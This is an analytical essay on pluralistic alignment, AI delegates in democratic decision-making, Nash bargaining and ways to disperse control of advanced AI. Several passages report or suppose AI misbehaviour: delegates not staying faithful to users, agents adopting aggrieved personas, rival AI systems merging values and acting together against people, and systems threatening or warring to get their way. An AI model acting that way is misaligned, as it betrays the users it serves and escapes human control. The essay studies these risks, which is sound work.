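Researchers call attempts to make AI systems reflect many people's different values, instead of a single set, "pluralistic alignment." In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how much it matters how developers handle disagreement. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate the toxicity, helpfulness and other qualities of a chatbot's answers to questions about gender. People who rated the same answer gave it different scores about 85% of the time.

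The researchers then trained models on the ratings. Toxicity fell about 53% further when they kept every rating than when they kept only the majority's verdict on each answer, though keeping every rating also gave the models more examples to learn from. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on different groups' ratings behaved differently.

A company could therefore preserve minority opinions better by not discarding them before training. But if values had converged, the ratings would contain no disagreement to preserve. The shopkeeper would have to wait until the company collected new ratings, and she would then be one rater among thousands. Ali and colleagues describe another kind of pluralistic model, which can adopt a particular perspective on request. It would help her more, because she could at least use it to write her case.

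### Sending a delegate

Researchers have begun to test Hidalgo's idea of giving each citizen a bot that learns her views and acts for her. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero 2026) uses data from volunteers who, during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, repeatedly chose between pairs of policies from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero and his co-authors, including Hidalgo, trained six models on some of the choices and had them predict the rest. The models generally did better than the rule that left-wing voters always pick Lula's policies and right-wing voters Bolsonaro's.

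Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had AI delegates argue with one another. In their main experiment, 746 Americans helped divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. Each person did this in three ways: by joining a discussion with four AI agents, by sending an agent to speak for them, and by giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction scores were 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1 out of ten, respectively. People thought sending a delegate was about as fair as taking part in person, although one complained that "my agent was steamrolled". No discussion included more than one person, so the experiment is little evidence of how people would feel if their delegates lost to their neighbours' delegates.

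An earlier trial gives a reason to distrust agreement between delegates. The researchers asked agents representing simulated people to write policies on swarms of AI agents, and in all 1,000 discussions they agreed at the earliest possible moment. The researchers then switched to budgets to give the agents something to disagree about, since money for one priority has to come from another. Delegates for a whole country might likewise agree at once that pensions should be "fair and sustainable".

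Delegates could also give citizens unequal influence. In nearly 6,000 further simulated discussions, agents gained influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their users' preferred figures. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 also did better. Even if every citizen had one vote, those who had a better model or knew which instructions to give would have more influence.

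The political economist Andrew Hall warns in *Building Political Superintelligence* that an AI delegate may not stay faithful to its user. When he and his colleagues gave AI agents repetitive, grinding work, the agents more often adopted the persona of aggrieved Marxists. He also found that he could reverse an AI system's advice on shareholder votes by slightly rewording the proposals. A company would also own the infrastructure the delegate ran on, and Hall wonders what would happen if a citizen told her delegate to file a complaint against that company.

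All these faults might matter less if users corrected their delegates, but *Habermolt*, which covers the one public platform that has reported figures, found that only 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion their delegate had submitted for them. Opinions that delegates wrote from memory were also more alike than those they wrote after interviewing their users on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. A user's correction could change what her delegate said in future, but the platform did not apply it to what the delegate had already said elsewhere.

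Convergence would make this problem worse. If 999 citizens in 1,000 favoured the tax cut, a delegate that ignored its user and always supported the cut would score 99.9% on a test of average accuracy and be wrong about every dissenter. The shopkeeper could correct her delegate, but after it had been right about her for years, she would have little reason to check it. In *AI + Democracy*, Siddarth (2025), who wants personal agents to become part of democratic infrastructure, says that people must be able to check them with very little effort, because most people don't love taking part in politics. A delegate that asked its user again before each important vote would be safer, though it would save her less time.

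### Deep democracy

Accurate delegates would still need a rule for combining what their users want. In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (2025), Tyler John proposes that developers align artificial general intelligence (AGI) with a process that responds to everything each person values and how strongly they value it. He contrasts this with elections in which 51% of voters can get all they want and leave the other 49% with nothing. In discussion with readers, he said he liked Nash bargaining as a method.

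People who use this method start from the default, which is what each of them would get if they failed to agree. They consider only outcomes that leave everyone at least as well off as the default. For each of these outcomes, they multiply everyone's gains over the default, and they choose the outcome with the largest product.

Suppose 100 people share some land. Sixty want it farmed and 40 want it forested, and each person's satisfaction is the share of the land that they use in the way she wants. If they fail to agree, the land lies idle and everyone gets zero. If they farm a share x, the product of their satisfactions is:

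x^60 × (1 − x)^40

The product of everyone's satisfactions is largest when 60/x = 40/(1 − x), which gives x = 0.6, so they farm 60% of the land and forest 40%. They would farm all of it under majority rule, or if they maximised the sum of their satisfactions, since 60x + 40(1 − x) = 40 + 20x, which is largest when x = 1. The product protects the minority because it falls to zero if anyone gets nothing.

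People can do better still if they bargain over several questions at once. For example, two equal groups might disagree about both land and schools. The first group gives land 9 points and schools 1, and the second does the reverse. Both groups get 5 points out of 10 if they split the difference on each question, but 9 if the first group decides about land and the second about schools.

One of John's readers questioned who would adopt the scheme. The reader argued that a person who controlled an AI system would usually do best by having it pursue her own aims, and that a company would lose customers if its models put a grand moral plan ahead of customers' requests. John replied that nearly everyone would do better under the scheme than under a race to build AGI first or an arbitrary dictator. He admitted that someone who already had great power might prefer to gamble on becoming the dictator.

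The same reader pointed out that Nash bargaining can produce far less total welfare than a society could have. Suppose 100 people divide a resource that one of them enjoys a thousand times as much as anyone else. Giving it all to her would produce a total welfare of 1,000. Nash bargaining would give each person a hundredth, for a total of about 11. John accepted that the difference can be drastic. He likes Nash bargaining partly because it doesn't require comparing one person's satisfaction with another's, and multiplying all of one person's scores by a thousand does not change the result.

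Readers also asked why people could not trade what they care about less for what they care about more. John largely agreed that they could, as long as they start with roughly equal wealth, and he is undecided between a political mechanism and a redistributive market. Trade works better for land than for the consumption tax, because everyone who shops has to pay the same rate.

The choice of default seems to me the most serious difficulty. If the people in the example were already farming all the land and treated that as the default, any new forest would leave the 60 farmers worse off, so the rule would exclude it and the 40 would get nothing. A reader who had tried Nash bargaining between moral views reported that the results were very sensitive to this choice, and John agreed that it was a problem. Whoever set the default would have much of the power that the method is supposed to share.

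### When everyone wants the same thing

Now suppose all 100 people want the land farmed. They will farm all of it whether they follow the majority or maximise the total or the product of everyone's satisfaction. If everyone ranked every option the same way, it would no longer matter which of these rules a country used.

It would matter again as soon as one of the 100 started to want a forest. Majority rule and maximising the total would both still give her nothing. Nash bargaining would give her 1% of the land, even if she never persuaded anyone. In this respect, deep democracy treats a lone dissenter better than elections do.

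But she gets her 1% only if somebody asks her again what she wants and idle land is still the default. After a year of farming, the others might well say that the default is a farm. The shopkeeper has a further problem, because a country cannot give one person her own share of a national tax rate. It could offer her a concession on another question, or a one in 50 million chance of deciding the rate by lottery, but neither would help her convince anybody.

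If values converged, someone would still need the power to order a new calculation, reset the default or replace the rule, and the important choice would be who held it. If only the AI system did, citizens would lack non-domination, even if their shares were generous.

### Keeping the last word

People could instead make the decisions themselves and use AI only to inform them. This would be worth little unless they could also choose the questions. Wichers reports that the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that people must be able to decide which issues reach the agenda. If an AI system drafted the ballot and offered a choice between cutting the tax by three points and cutting it by five, voters would make the final decision, but the shopkeeper would still have no option to support.

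Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, describes in the talk *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care* how the country let citizens shape an agenda with some help from AI. When scammers began using fake videos of famous people to advertise investments, the government sent 200,000 text messages, and anyone could help set the agenda online. A representative group of 447 citizens then discussed the problem at 44 virtual tables, while AI systems transcribed and summarised what they said. Their proposals won over 85% support across party lines, and the legislature changed the law within months.

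That worked because the legislature chose to act. Siddarth, whose organisation helped run the assembly, points out that consulting people does little by itself to constrain power, since they usually cannot make anyone listen. Citizens also need to be able to reverse a decision once they have seen its effects, which takes more than a second vote. If AI systems ran the tax office and no official still knew how to run it, citizens could vote to restore the old tax rate, but no official could put it into effect.

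Wichers distinguishes tools that feed into political conflict from tools that replace it. She puts the Habermas Machine in the second group because it produces the agreed statement itself. Her main example of the first group is the chatbot of Team Mirai, the Japanese party that declined to promise a consumption tax cut.

The AI engineer Takahiro Anno founded Team Mirai in May 2025. The Star's *The AI Evangelists on a mission to shake up Japan* (2026) reports that the party had about 2,600 members and won 11 of the 465 seats in the lower house, more than the five it had hoped for. It received 3.97 million votes, according to Asia Times (2026). Sanders and Schneier's *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* (2026) reports that people have spent about 8,000 hours with the party's AI interviewer, which answers their questions and challenges their reasoning. The party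 offered families a child tax credit and lower social insurance contributions instead of a tax cut.

It is hard to tell how much the AI contributed to this policy. Wichers credits the chatbot with helping the party find voters whom others had neglected. Sanders and Schneier write that the party "maintained" its position after reviewing dozens of suggestions from the public, so it may have already held that position. Either way, politicians chose and defended the policy, and voters could punish them for it.

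The software also set limits that no voter had chosen. Team Mirai published part of the chatbot's source code, and Wichers reports that it included a list of "NG words" (for "no good") that restricted the chatbot's responses on some issues. It is unclear whether the party knew about the particular restrictions. The chatbot relied on Claude, so Anthropic's decisions also limited it, and nobody could find those limits by reading the party's code. If such a list had blocked a word the shopkeeper needed to explain her objection, the party might have concluded that nobody objected.

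Since the election, Team Mirai has chosen to cooperate with its rivals. Adnkronos' *Team Mirai Faces Challenge of How to Confront Takaichi Govt* (2026) reports that it will limit its candidates in next spring's local elections and try to build a record by submitting bills jointly with both governing and opposition parties. The governing Liberal Democratic Party has agreed to use two of Team Mirai's tools, one that explains bills and one that tracks political money. Anno calls Team Mirai a "utility party". Such a party might suit a country whose citizens all wanted the same things, but the shopkeeper would need one willing to oppose a popular law.

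Hall wants AI to inform politics on a much larger scale. He uses "political superintelligence" for tools that would help citizens, representatives and institutions to understand facts and trade-offs, challenge power and act more effectively. People would have to build it in three layers:

- Information: AI helps voters to understand politics and governments to find out what is going wrong.
- Representation: delegates watch council meetings, file comments and track what politicians do between elections.
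- Governance: people write rules that make AI systems answer to citizens and not to the companies that own them.

Hall thinks governance is the hardest part. Each AI company interprets and enforces its own charter and can rewrite it at any time. Hall also tried letting a group of AI agents govern themselves, but their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they got almost nothing done. He accepts that no amount of intelligence can resolve conflicts of values. Convergence would remove that obstacle, but citizens would need the governance layer just as much, because agreement alone would give them no control over the companies.

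Giving humans the last word can be useful to citizens even if their votes nearly always go the same way, provided that a small number of people can reopen a question everyone else considers closed. Critics could say that voting would be an empty ceremony. If all citizens trusted similar AI advisers, they would approve whatever the advisers recommended, and voting would only cause delay. That may be true of most votes.

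The country could not hold a referendum whenever somebody changed her mind. If 50 million voters each spent ten minutes on a question, it would take more than eight million hours. 5,000 signatures could be enough to call an assembly of a few hundred citizens, as in Taiwan, and the assembly could decide whether to put the question to everyone. The shopkeeper would have to persuade 5,000 people, then most of the assembly, then half the country. She would probably fail, but she could try again, and other people with doubts would learn from each attempt that they were not alone.

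### Many places and many systems

She would find it much easier to persuade a town. If 1,000 of a town's 1,500 voters came to agree with her, they would have almost no effect on a vote of 50 million. But if towns could set some taxes, these voters could raise the money themselves and give it to local pensioners.

People still differ widely on some questions that AI raises. Siddarth's organisation has consulted people in 70 countries and found sharp disagreement about whether people should have relationships with AI systems. She suggests letting different places have different policies. But Madison pointed out that a small community is more likely to contain a majority that can oppress everyone else. A dissenter in a close-knit town might need national rights to protect her, and enough money to move away.

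Tang would apply the same principle to AI systems. In Japanese Shinto, a kami may be the spirit of one river or one forest, and a river's guardian has no ambition to manage the forest. Tang wants AI systems with similarly narrow purposes. Each would have a cap on its resources, an expiry date and an agreement not to expand, and would need fresh democratic approval before taking on anything new. The systems would follow shared rules when dealing with one another, and a national system would step in only where a local one could not solve the problem.

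Some readers of the talk doubted that this would last. One argued that an AI system without such limits would have a huge advantage, much as the most influential people tend to be the most ambitious. Tang replied that societies should make defence easier than attack, so that cooperation becomes the better strategy. Another reader expected rival AI systems to merge their values into a compromise and act together, leaving people with little to offer them. Systems that already shared the same values would not need to negotiate a compromise. Tang's arrangement would then depend on whether the people in each place could switch off or replace their own system without asking the others.

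Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, asks how control of AI could stay spread among many people as it became superintelligent. He wants many people to have their own AI systems, which he distinguishes from a single system that takes orders from a government or a popular vote. He thinks liberal democracy might survive a gradual transition, in which developers would give everyone a capable assistant that was not superintelligent, improve it slightly, give everyone the new version, and repeat.

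If the new version were only a small improvement, a company that kept it for itself would risk a conflict with the rest of the world that it could not win. How small the improvement must be depends on the company's share of the world's computing power. As a rough illustration, suppose a side's strength is its computing power multiplied by how effectively its AI uses that power. To overpower everyone else, a company with 5% of the world's computing power would need AI more than 19 times as effective as theirs, while a company with 40% would need AI more than 1.5 times as effective.

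Dickens gives the plan perhaps a 1% to 10% chance of working. He would prefer an international treaty to stop the development of dangerous AI. He points out that dispersing AI would need much the same enforcement, including monitoring chips and a way to shut down data centres if one party cheated.

He also names dangers that would remain even if the plan succeeded. If attack is easier than defence, one person with a superintelligent assistant could do catastrophic damage. Systems with different goals might go to war, take revenge, or threaten torture to get what they want. Personal assistants would also do little for beings that cannot assert their rights, such as factory-farmed chickens, which won't have assistants. Shared values would make conflict between the systems less likely, but they could make things worse for the chickens. If those values gave animals little weight, no one would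 use an assistant on the animals' behalf.

The shopkeeper's own assistant could examine the pension fund's accounts, find people who might agree with her and draft a bill, all without a ministry's permission. But it would have to keep working for her even after she had rejected values it shared with every other AI system. A dissenter who preferred sabotage to persuasion would want the same loyalty from his assistant. The country would therefore have to decide what assistants must not help with, and the shopkeeper would need a way to challenge those limits too.
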